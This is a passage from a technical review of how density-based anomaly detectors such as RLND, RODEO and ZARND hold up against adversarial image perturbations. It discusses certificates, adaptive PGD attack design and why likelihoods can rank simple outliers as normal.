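| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

Without smoothing, the same score falls to 0.260 and 0.035 under these attacks. ROSS is a large improvement, and at σ = 0.1 it protects about equally against attacks in both directions, but an AUROC of 0.55 is still little better than guessing. The 25 copies run in parallel, so the time per image rises only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

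These attacks followed the gradient of the unsmoothed score. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself by averaging gradients over noise, and found this attack weaker by about 3 points of AUROC. They used only 5 noisy copies and one perturbation budget, 4/255, in that test.

A percentile certificate could not confirm the results in the table. Even at 2/255, a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean length of 0.43, or 4.3 times the noise level of 0.1, so the certificate would depend on a score that only about one noisy copy in 150,000 exceeds. It would also cover only the median but not the bonus, which divides by the spread of the scores and can change abruptly when that spread is small.

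### Guarantees that assume the constant

*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* trains a network f to output −x for normal inputs x. The anomaly score is the length of the error, ‖f(x) + x‖. If f has Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm, then by the triangle inequality the score's Lipschitz constant is at most L + 1.

The proof is correct, but training places no limit on L, and the paper computes neither L nor a certified radius for any dataset. The bound also cannot become very tight. For example, a network that outputs exactly −x has L = 1, so the theorem allows its score to change by 2ε, even though that score is always zero.

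The method is accurate and fast on clean tabular data. Across 47 datasets, its average AUROC rank of 5.7 was the best of 45 detectors. It scored the largest dataset, with about 299,000 rows and 500 columns, in 1.5 seconds, while the diffusion-based runner-up took 13.6 hours. It looks weaker on images, with an AUROC of 0.76 for telling 7s from 1s. *ARTA* (2026), which presents a detector for time series, also assumes a Lipschitz constant, with respect to the sum of absolute changes, and states that its bound gives no global robustness guarantee.

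### What a certificate for RLND would require

The robust prior lowers an average over synthetic images, so no value of the penalty, however good, translates into a safe radius for a given input. But the model underneath has a structure that one could certify. Its score depends mostly on the measured distance ‖x − f(g(x))‖, where g is the encoder and f the decoder. If their constants are L_g and L_f, this distance has a constant of at most

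1 + L_f · L_g

If the isometry and pseudo-inverse penalties worked perfectly at every input, both constants would be 1 and the bound would be 2. With the threshold at 4.8, an inlier at distance 3 would be safe against any perturbation shorter than 0.9, leaving aside the small influence of the latent density. At the training budget of 2.4, the distance could change by as much as 4.8, so the certificate would cover only inliers that the model reconstructs exactly and outliers whose measured distance exceeds 9.6.

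The two penalties don't enforce these constants, because they are also averages over random points and directions. Orthonormal layers like those of Barrett and colleagues would enforce them everywhere. But if reconstruction needed constants of 5 to 10 in each network, as in their VAEs, the bound would rise from 2 to between 26 and 101, and the safe radius of the same inlier would shrink from 0.9 to between 0.02 and 0.07.

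## Testing the defence against attackers who know it

Almohsen and colleagues tested RLND under attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with equal numbers of inliers and outliers. They moved every test inlier a distance ε away from the manifold and every test outlier the same distance towards it. The table gives the AUROC.

| ε | MNIST, GPNDI | MNIST, RLND | Fashion-MNIST, GPNDI | Fashion-MNIST, RLND |
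|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.921 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.935 | 0.968 |
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.850 | 0.834 | 0.923 |
| 3 | 0.470 | 0.581 | 0.647 | 0.836 |

RLND is ahead in every row. At ε = 3 it leads by 0.111 on MNIST and 0.189 on Fashion-MNIST, far more than on clean data. GPNDI's AUROC of 0.921 on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.5 looks wrong, because it is 0.935 at ε = 1 and a stronger attack should lower it. The F1 score for the same test is also 0.921, so someone probably copied it into the wrong row. The correct value should lie between 0.935 and 0.979.

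Because of RLND's extra training, this attacker needs a larger budget to reduce its AUROC to the same level as GPNDI's, by roughly 0.4 on MNIST and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST. Interpolation between the rows shows that RLND at ε = 3 does as well as GPNDI at about ε = 2.6 on MNIST and about ε = 2 on Fashion-MNIST. The attack still does serious damage on MNIST at ε = 2.4, the budget used to train RLND, where RLND's interpolated AUROC is about 0.74.

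The F1 scores look better than they are, because a detector that accepts everything already scores 0.667 in this test. At ε = 3 on MNIST, GPNDI scores 0.706 and RLND 0.726. On Fashion-MNIST they score 0.737 and 0.814. For 1,000 inliers and 1,000 outliers, the published precision and recall at ε = 3 imply approximately these numbers of accepted images:

| | Inliers accepted | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
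| MNIST, GPNDI | 950 | 699 |
| MNIST, RLND | 950 | 620 |
| Fashion-MNIST, GPNDI | 958 | 618 |
| Fashion-MNIST, RLND | 917 | 316 |

RLND halves the number of outliers accepted on Fashion-MNIST, but it still accepts 62% of outliers on MNIST. Almohsen and colleagues write that RLND outperforms GPNDI on all metrics and in all conditions, but GPNDI accepts more inliers in the Fashion-MNIST test at ε = 3.

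The recall figures also suggest that the threshold changed between tests. GPNDI's recall on MNIST falls from 0.951 on clean images to 0.902 at ε = 1, then climbs back to 0.950 at ε = 3. With a fixed threshold, pushing inliers further out should make the detector reject more of them. Almohsen and colleagues most likely chose a new threshold for each ε to maximise F1. An operator has to set the threshold without knowing how strong an attack will be. With the MNIST boundary fixed at a distance of about 4.8, an inlier would have to start within 1.8 of the manifold to still be accepted after a push of 3, so recall in use could be far below 0.95. The AUROC is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

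### A test along the training line

Every perturbation in the test follows 1_x, the direction from the model's reconstruction to the image. The robust prior perturbs its synthetic images along the same line, so the test mainly checks whether RLND can handle the kind of perturbation it trained on. An adaptive attack would instead search for the perturbation that changes the score most. Almohsen and colleagues leave PGD and other attacks to future work, and nobody seems to have published a PGD test, a replication or a follow-up since.

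The gradient of the measured distance shows what the straight push ignores. With encoder g, decoder f and their Jacobians J_g and J_f,

r(x) = ‖x − f(g(x))‖

∇r(x) = 1_x − J_gᵀ J_fᵀ 1_x

The straight push follows only the first term. If the encoder finds the closest point on the manifold, the reconstruction error is perpendicular to the manifold, so J_fᵀ 1_x and the second term are both zero. But suppose the reconstruction error is 10 degrees off perpendicular. With an isometric decoder, J_fᵀ 1_x then has a length of sin 10°, or 0.17. If the encoder magnifies changes tenfold in the corresponding latent direction, the second term has a length of 1.7, compared with 1 for the first. PGD would follow both terms and find a much more damaging direction.

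Tests of the older GPND suggest that the difference could be large. Lo and colleagues' PGD attack lowered GPND's MNIST AUROC to 0.128 with a budget of 25/255 per pixel, which is at most 3.1 in Euclidean length. The straight push with ε = 3 leaves GPNDI at 0.470. The comparison is rough because GPND lacks GPNDI's isometry penalties and Lo and colleagues scored images by reconstruction error alone.

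The attack direction also comes from the attacked model's own reconstructions. If the extra training made RLND's reconstructions a worse guide to the closest point on the manifold, the attack on RLND would be weaker than the one on GPNDI, and RLND would look more robust than it is. But the test may also be too harsh, because moving an image along the reconstruction error can make pixels darker than black or brighter than white. An image file can't store such values, and the paper doesn't mention clipping them.

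### How earlier defences passed weak tests

Many defences have done well in their designers' tests and then failed against a better attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs to image classifiers. One method flagged inputs whose internal features had a low estimated density. Attacks that ignored the detector tended to produce such inputs, but it missed those from an attack designed to raise the density estimate as well as fool the classifier.

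*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on gradients being of little use to an attacker, for example because of a random or non-differentiable step. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One of the seven defences, PixelDefend, uses an autoregressive density model to move each input towards higher likelihood before it reaches a classifier. The attack on PixelDefend ran this step as designed, but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged.

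Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, including one that classifies images by their likelihood under a generative model. The designers of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, but had not tailored them closely enough to each defence. Running a standard PGD attack once would therefore not be enough to test RLND.

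Researchers who test detectors of adversarial inputs now often include the detector in the attack's objective. For example, the adaptive attack in *USAD* (2026) uses PGD to maximise the classifier's loss minus the detector's test statistic. This favours inputs that the classifier misclassifies and the detector does not flag.

Anomaly detectors can look robust because the attack targets the wrong quantity. OSAD, for example, combines an image classifier with a rule for recognising outliers, and its designers attacked only the classifier. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks on both targets. Attacking the classifier lowered the AUROC for detecting outliers from 0.827 to only 0.813, while attacking the detection score lowered it to 0.544.

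Even a small difference in an attack's objective can affect its strength. Lo and colleagues also tried maximising the error between the clean image and the reconstruction of the altered one. They found this much weaker than attacking the actual score, which compares the altered image with its own reconstruction.

### What a fair test of RLND would involve

The attack should target the negative log-likelihood that the detector computes. For a 28 × 28 image and 16 latent variables, this is

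s(x) = −log p_Z(g(x)) + 767 log r(x) − log p_r(r(x)) + constant

where p_Z is the latent density and p_r the histogram of distances. The gradient has to pass through both the encoder and the decoder, so that the attack can exploit any errors they make.

The attack has to use the logarithm of the likelihood, because the raw likelihoods of most MNIST images are too large for the computer to store. An attack on the raw likelihoods would get no usable gradient, so the detector would seem immune.

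The histogram causes a similar problem. It is flat within each bin and jumps at the edges, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack needs a smooth curve fitted to it. The success of an attack should still be judged on the original histogram, since otherwise the test would measure a different detector. Because the term in log r dominates the score, it also makes sense to attack r alone, which needs no histogram.

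To allow every direction within a Euclidean budget, PGD can repeat

δ ← Π( δ + α · y · ∇s(x + δ) / ‖∇s(x + δ)‖ )

with y = +1 for inliers and −1 for outliers. Here Π shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer and keeps all pixels within the valid range. Dividing by the gradient's length replaces the sign function of the maximum-norm attack, which would spread the budget evenly over all pixels.

PGD can get stuck, so it should start from several random points within the budget and keep the most damaging result for each image. One of the starting points should be the straight push, clipped to valid pixels, which guarantees that the new attack is at least as strong as a valid version of the published one. For outliers, another good starting point can be found by searching the latent space for the closest point on the manifold and moving the image towards it.

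That search also helps to judge the attack on outliers, because an outlier's measured distance can't fall below its true distance minus ε. If the search has found the closest point and PGD gets near this limit, a better attack could hardly reduce the distance further. Inliers have no equivalent limit.

The number of attack steps should increase until the results stop changing. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that 10 steps were enough for two older defences, but their own detector needed 50. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) found that their detector's average AUROC fell from 0.631 with 5 steps to 0.618 with 40, and barely changed between 40 and 120.

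Tests need to cover attacks on outliers and attacks on inliers, separately and together, because a defence can work against one and fail against the other. For example, ATOM, a detector trained only against attacks on outliers, had an average AUROC of 0.646 when Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked outliers and 0.095 when they attacked inliers.

Attacking inliers and outliers at once moves their scores towards each other, which in effect doubles the attack budget. Azizmalayeri and colleagues include this setting but consider one-sided attacks more reasonable in practice. The published RLND results cover only the two-sided case. A fuller test would add one-sided attacks, fix the threshold on clean validation data, and report how many inliers and outliers the detector accepts under each attack.

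**Attacks without the model's gradients.** Square Attack changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it works even if the gradients are useless. An attacker can also compute the perturbation on a different model and apply it to the target model. Both attacks are usually weaker than PGD with full access to the model. If either did better than PGD on RLND, the gradients would be misleading and the PGD results would be weak evidence of robustness.

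Transferred attacks are also a realistic threat to scores based on reconstruction. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an attack on an autoencoder that doesn't depend on which detector uses the autoencoder. The same images, altered by 3/255 or 4/255, generally reduce the AUROC of three detectors of AI-generated images to 0.5 or less. The attack works best when the attacker and the detector use the same autoencoder. An attacker without access to RLND could train a similar autoencoder on the same kind of images and try the same attack.

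A uniform grey image differs from any other image by at most 0.5 per pixel, so it lies within a Euclidean distance of 14 of every 28 × 28 image. With a budget of ε = 14, an attacker can therefore turn every inlier and outlier into the same grey image, and no detector can then have an AUROC above 0.5. If a two-sided attack with this budget leaves the AUROC above 0.5, the attack is faulty. The straight push would probably fail this check because it always uses the whole budget. For example, it would push an outlier at distance 6 from a flat manifold through the manifold to distance 8 on the other side.

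*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested several budgets, and its results show why the end of the curve deserves attention. It used 50 steps of PGD to disguise adversarial nodes in a graph by changing their features but not their position. On data from Reddit, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.07 at the largest budget, but on a second dataset it stayed at 0.66. A result like the second can mean that the detector is robust, that the attack is too weak, or that the score depends partly on something the attacker can't change, such as a node's neighbours. The third explanation can't apply to RLND, because its whole score depends on pixels that the attacker controls.

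GPNDI should be tested against the same attacks, both in its original form and after 30 more epochs of training without the robust prior. The further-trained version is needed to rule out longer training as the cause of any gain.

### Strong attacks on other detectors

Azizmalayeri and colleagues applied such attacks to a wide range of detectors. The inliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, and the outliers came from eight other datasets. PGD could change each colour value by up to 8/255. It ran for 10 steps against existing detectors and 100 against the group's own detector, ATD. The table gives some of the AUROC results.

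| Detector | Clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian density, ordinary features | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Density ratio, ordinary features | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| Gaussian density, robust features | 0.789 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.369 |
| Density ratio, robust features | 0.878 | 0.602 | 0.606 | 0.258 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
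| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The first four rows are the most relevant to density-based detection. These detectors fit one Gaussian per class to features from a classifier, and the ratio versions compare that density with a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. With features from an ordinary network, the Gaussian density has the best clean AUROC in the table and the worst under the two-sided attack. Attacking inliers does more damage than attacking outliers, as it did with the Gaussians and flows in pixel space.

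Features from an adversarially trained classifier help a great deal, but the two detectors that use them still score below chance when both inliers and outliers are attacked with PGD. ALOE, which trains on attacked inliers and outliers, also scores below chance. Its original test on CIFAR-10 used a budget of only 1/255, so it could not reveal this failure.

ATD is the exception. It trains a discriminator on robust features from attacked inliers, attacked food photographs that serve as known outliers, and artificial outliers from a generator. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested it with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, which lowered the two-sided AUROC only slightly, from 0.693 under PGD to 0.688. Attacks transferred from other detectors left the AUROC at 0.865 or more. Both results suggest that PGD had not got stuck in its search for a strong attack.

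HALO, the detector by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, trains a classifier to make confident predictions for inliers and evenly spread ones for known outliers, and to keep both stable under attack. They tested it with 40 steps of PGD at the same budget of 8/255, using CIFAR-10 as the inliers and six outlier datasets. HALO's average AUROC was 0.911 on clean data, 0.778 with attacked inliers, 0.796 with attacked outliers and 0.618 with both attacked. A comparable detector without adversarial training fell from 0.966 on clean data to almost zero when both were attacked.

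HALO's robustness depends heavily on the data. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as the inliers, no detector they tried had a two-sided AUROC above 0.5. They also tested transferred attacks and a version of Square Attack, and found both somewhat less effective than PGD.

RODEO addresses the same problem as RLND more directly, since it often has only one class of inliers and has to create its own outliers. Mirzaei and colleagues attacked both inliers and outliers using PGD with 1,000 steps and 10 random restarts, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for larger ones. Over eleven datasets, RODEO's average AUROC was 0.837 on clean images and 0.635 under attack. The average for EXOE, a competing method that uses a large pretrained model of images and text, fell from 0.865 to 0.003.

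RODEO's AUROC was 0.946 under attack on MNIST, and on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 0.956 to 0.872. But on the industrial photographs of MVTec AD, it fell from 0.615 on clean images to 0.149 under attack. RODEO's average AUROC was 0.638 under AutoAttack and 0.626 under a newer variant, close to the PGD result.

The choice of training outliers matters even more under attack than on clean data. On MNIST, the AUROC under attack was 0.116 with Gaussian noise as the training outliers and 0.428 with unrelated photographs. Mirzaei and colleagues use a Gaussian calculation to explain why distant outliers make poor training examples. In that calculation, the best classifier puts its boundary halfway between the inliers and the training outliers, which may be far from the halfway point between the inliers and the real outliers.

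Suppose inliers with variance 1 are centred on 0, real outliers with the same variance are centred on 4, and the attacker can move inputs by 0.5. If the training outliers are also centred on 4, the boundary lies at 2 and the attacker can cause about 7% of each group to be misclassified. If they are centred on 7, the boundary moves to 3.5 and the attacker can get half of the real outliers accepted. Training outliers can also be too close to the inliers, a case the theorem doesn't cover. If they are centred on 2, the boundary moves to 1 and the attacker can get 31% of inliers rejected. With the printed settings, RLND's synthetic outliers start only just outside the accepted region, so the second problem is more relevant.

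*Killing It with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) presents ZARND, a detector that uses no synthetic outliers. ZARND takes a network that others have trained adversarially on ImageNet and stores the network's features for the normal images. To compute a new image's anomaly score, it sums the distances from the image's features to the k nearest stored ones. The detector needs no further training, hence the name "zero-shot".

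They attacked this score through the feature network using 100-step PGD with one random start. The budget was 4/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. The table gives the AUROC of ZARND and of the same method with ordinary features.

| Dataset | Ordinary features, clean | Ordinary features, PGD | ZARND, clean | ZARND, PGD | ZARND, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.960 | 0.000 | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.952 |
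| Fashion-MNIST | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.950 | 0.895 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.000 | 0.897 | 0.624 | 0.606 |
| MVTec AD | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.716 | 0.301 | 0.288 |

The scoring rule is the same in both cases, so the robustness comes from the features. AutoAttack was slightly stronger than PGD against ZARND, but weaker against MSAD on MNIST. MSAD, which uses ordinary pretrained features, had an AUROC of 0.032 under PGD and 0.141 under AutoAttack. This is a good reason to run several attacks and keep the worst result.

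### Why these figures can't be ranked against RLND's

RLND and RODEO have both faced attacks on MNIST with a single digit as the inlier class. RODEO's attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255, which in a 28 × 28 image gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 0.88. RLND's Euclidean budget of ε = 1 allows all of these perturbations and many more. On these figures, RLND appears to do better against a more powerful attacker, with an AUROC of 0.966 compared with RODEO's 0.946.

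RLND's attacker tried only one perturbation per image, while RODEO's ran 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) from 10 starting points. A larger perturbation budget doesn't make an attack stronger if the attacker tries only one direction within it, so RLND's figure could fall a long way under a more thorough search.

The choice of norm also affects which defences do well, because only a Euclidean limit lets an attacker concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. A limit on each pixel allows a faint pattern over the entire image, and the Euclidean length of that pattern grows with image size. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of only 2/255 per pixel can reach a Euclidean length of 3.0, the largest allowed in the RLND tests, although it is almost invisible.

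Results also vary between papers that test the same detector. PrincipaLS, the latent filter of Lo and colleagues, has an attacked AUROC on MNIST of 0.764 in the RODEO paper and 0.831 in the ZARND paper, where the attack has half the budget and fewer steps. ATD's two-sided AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.693 in its own paper, but its results average 0.489 in the HALO tests. For those tests, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used partly different outliers and trained ATD's feature network without the extra images that ATD's designers had used. When they gave both ATD and HALO extra images, ATD's average rose to 0.591, close to HALO's 0.608.

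RODEO and ZARND also use networks pretrained on large image collections, whereas RLND trains a small autoencoder from scratch. To isolate the value of the robust prior, a comparison would have to give all detectors the same data and run the same search against each one's actual score.

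## Anomalies that a robust density can still miss

An attacker defeats a density-based detector by moving an input's likelihood across the threshold. A detector can also fail on unaltered inputs if it assigns some anomalies a higher density than normal inputs. The robust prior defends against attacks by discouraging large changes in the likelihood, which only helps if the likelihood was right to begin with. If an unperturbed outlier lies well inside the accepted region, a robust model still accepts it, and a certificate would only prove that no small perturbation can get it rejected.

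### House numbers among photographs

The standard example is from *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018), which trained Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles and then scored SVHN photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, so the outliers' log-likelihood was higher by about 3,300 bits per image. Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST clothes gave new clothes 2.958 bits per dimension and MNIST digits 1.833.

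The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN images higher likelihoods across the whole distribution of scores, not just for a few odd images. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder showed the same pattern, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glows left the gap almost unchanged. The effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

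Nalisnick and colleagues explain that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean but 20%, 11% and 21% less variance in the three colour channels. For a version of Glow that changes volume equally everywhere, they approximate the log-likelihood around the shared mean and find that the lower-variance dataset should score higher whatever the model's parameters are. Under a spherical Gaussian over 3,072 values, for example, outliers with the same mean and 20% less variance score 307 nats higher on average than inliers, whose scores have a standard deviation of only 39 nats.

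A more general explanation uses entropy, the average number of bits that an ideal code needs for samples from a distribution. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity from earlier work. For inliers from P, outliers from Q and a model p,

E_P(log p) − E_Q(log p) = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here H is the entropy, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the number of extra bits the model uses because it does not match the distribution. The difference should be positive, but it is negative if the outliers are so simple that their low entropy outweighs the mismatch.

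The scores of Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough estimate of both effects. A Glow model trained on SVHN uses 2.057 bits per dimension to encode house numbers, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 uses about 0.33 more. But the house numbers are about 1.41 bits per dimension simpler than the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the CIFAR-10 model still uses 1.08 fewer bits per dimension for them than for the photographs.

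Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists three candidates: inliers do not lie where the density is highest, models estimate the density badly, and the likelihood depends mostly on low-level features that many datasets share. The first occurs in a high-dimensional Gaussian, where the density peaks at the mean but nearly all samples lie in a shell far from it. This mismatch motivates the typicality test, which flags inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

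An attacker could probably evade a typicality test without computing gradients. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images, and a standard deviation of about 0.01, or less than three grey levels, was enough to lower nearly all of their likelihoods below those of CIFAR-10 images. Slightly less noise should therefore give an SVHN image a typical score.

### Why a perfect density is not enough

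Le Lan and Dinh argue that density-based anomaly detection could still fail even if the model had learned the true density. They propose the principle that, with unlimited data, an invertible change of representation should not change which things count as anomalies, because it loses no information. Density thresholds violate this principle even in one dimension.

Suppose grains of dust land evenly on a disc of radius 1, and a sensor records each grain's distance r from the centre. Outer rings have more area, so the density of r is 2r. A second sensor records r² and a third records r⁴. The change-of-variables formula gives a density of 2r/(2r) = 1 for r² and 2r/(4r³) = 1/(2r²) for r⁴. The table shows which grains a detector flags if it rejects the 5% with the lowest density.

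| Recorded value | Density at r = 0.1 | Density at r = 0.9 | Grains flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.2 | 1.8 | r below 0.224 |
| r² | 1 | 1 | No basis for choosing |
| r⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | r above 0.975 |

All three densities are exact and describe the same grains, but one detector rejects the centre and another rejects the rim. The density in the middle row is uniform because r² is the cumulative distribution function of r, and applying a continuous variable's own cumulative distribution function to it always gives a uniform variable. With more dimensions, one can transform the first coordinate this way, then each further coordinate using its distribution given the previous ones. The typicality test also fails on the result, because every point has the same density, which is therefore typical.

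Requiring the data to follow a known distribution does not help. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of any chosen inlier and outlier while leaving the overall distribution, such as a standard normal, unchanged. The map rotates a small region around the two points until they swap places.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even if nobody records r⁴, ordinary pixel values also depend on arbitrary choices, such as how a manufacturer tuned the camera's sensor and how someone shrank the image. They construct an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all in shades of black, with about one white pixel in 1,000 and one pixel in 10,000 of a particular dark grey. (The paper misprints the white share, but its equal densities for black and white imply this value.) A viewer would pick out the white pixels, but a density threshold flags only the dark grey. The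 true density is as high for white as for black because the black pixels are spread over a thousand times the volume.

This argument proves that density alone cannot define an anomaly, but it doesn't establish why Glow gives house numbers a higher density than photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the model. They assume that photographs and house numbers never overlap, so a perfect density for photographs would be zero at every house number. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. But with so little noise, the density would still be far lower at a house number than at any photograph. Estimation error therefore remains a plausible explanation for this pair of datasets.

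Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating prior knowledge explicitly, for instance through a ratio of two densities at the same point. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. If faulty grains have distances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio of normal to faulty density is 2r for all three sensors. In the SVHN example, comparing the CIFAR-10 model with the SVHN model would give a log-ratio of about 1,000 bits in favour of the SVHN model for an average house number. This method requires guessing what the outliers look like.

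### Do isometry and a perturbation budget supply that knowledge?

GPNDI's distance-preserving decoder removes some of the arbitrariness. The map that swaps an inlier and an outlier has to distort distances, so the decoder rules it out for the latent variables. But the decoder preserves distances measured in pixel values, so anything arbitrary about measuring distance that way remains.

Image files, for example, usually store roughly the square root of the light intensity. Raising the intensity from 0 to 0.04 uses as much of a Euclidean budget as raising it from 0.96 to 1, but after taking square roots, the first change is 0.20 and the second only 0.02. A decoder that is isometric for one encoding is therefore not isometric for the other, and the perturbation ball also changes shape.

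The ball encodes the knowledge that a small change should not turn a normal image into an anomaly. Pixel values are the right coordinates for measuring such a change if the attacker's limit or the sensor's noise applies to them. However, the ball provides no information about images that are far apart, such as whether a house number belongs with photographs of animals.

The robust prior is also a ratio, but it compares densities at different points (the synthetic outliers and the synthetic inliers), so the volume factors cancel only if the re-encoding stretches space equally everywhere. In the dust example, the density at r = 0.1 divided by the density at r = 0.9 is 0.11 for the first sensor and 81 for the third.

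### Likelihood on learned features

Another way to choose coordinates is to use the features of a pretrained network. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) pass each image through a fixed encoder and train a small diffusion model on the resulting feature vectors. They calculate a likelihood by following the diffusion model's deterministic path from the features to a simple distribution and adding up the changes in volume. The inliers were the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the outliers came from four other collections. The table gives the likelihood's average AUROC beside that of a nearest-neighbour score on the same features.

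| Encoder | Encoder's training | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Labelled images | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | Unlabelled images | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| BiT (convolutional) | Labelled images | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| MAE | Unlabelled images | 0.638 | 0.666 |

Giving the diffusion model the class predicted for each image raised the AUROC with ViT features to 0.964, just ahead of the best competitor's 0.962. The choice of encoder matters much more than the choice of score, as expected from Le Lan and Dinh's argument. With MAE features, the likelihood tended to rank iNaturalist plant photographs as more normal than the inliers (AUROC 0.414). ViT was trained on a labelled collection much broader than the 1,000 inlier classes, so its good result partly reflects training on other objects.

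Feature extraction can discard what distinguishes an anomaly before the density model is applied. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the outliers. The task did not require telling cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. A Gaussian-based distance score on those features had an AUROC of 0.537. They also found that even a classifier trained on the features of known inliers and outliers could not fully separate the two on difficult datasets.

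Ding and colleagues did not test deliberate perturbations. These are likely to cause problems, because the attacks by Azizmalayeri and colleagues completely defeated a Gaussian density on ordinary features. Better features can correct the ranking of unperturbed outliers without protecting the detector against such attacks.

### Adding noise to correct for entropy

Kim and Yoon keep the likelihood in pixel space and try to remove the advantage of simple outliers. Their method, SPEM, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

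(1 − λ)α

to each test image before a flow scores it. Here λ is the image's greatest similarity to any training image, according to a pretrained feature network, and α sets the overall strength. Unfamiliar images get more noise, which raises their entropy and lowers their likelihood. The table gives AUROC for a residual flow, with the inliers named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA faces | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
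|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.997 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.770 | 0.994 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| SPEM, noise without the image | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Similarity λ alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.945 | 1.000 |

The last two rows make it doubtful that the corrected likelihood contributes anything. Replacing the image with pure noise doesn't reduce performance, so the flow is mostly measuring how much noise the method added. Using λ alone works at least as well.

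Kim and Yoon respond with a test in which they draw λ at random, so that it separates inliers from outliers only moderately well. With SVHN as the inliers and three other datasets as the outliers, SPEM's AUROC was 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.76 for λ alone. But the plain likelihood already scores at least 0.995 on all three, so SPEM made the flow much worse at detecting outliers.

Their main experiments don't include an attacker either. An attacker could perturb an outlier to raise λ, which would reduce the noise and restore the high likelihood that the method was meant to correct.

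### Tables of measurements

The problem is much rarer outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) compares a simple flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and the runner-up had 0.836. The flow fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, about yeast proteins, where 8 of the 13 other detectors did too.

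They count a low score as a failure of likelihood only if most competitors do better and each of those leads by a clear margin. This rule is lenient, since a single competitor with a tiny lead is enough to keep a low score from counting as a failure. The conclusion doesn't depend on the rule, though, because no competitor beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset. Tuning may have helped somewhat, because for every method they chose the settings with the best average AUROC on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies.

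Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of features and the correlations between them. When they reduced CIFAR-100 and SVHN images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC of a flow trained on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.084 to 0.349. They also estimated that the number of dimensions the data occupy is at most 2% of the number of pixel values for four image collections, but 7 out of 10 for one tabular dataset.

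Strong correlations also create the narrow directions that make a density easy to attack, so likelihoods of tabular data might be more robust. The main experiments don't test this because they include no deliberate perturbations.

### What the synthetic outliers leave out

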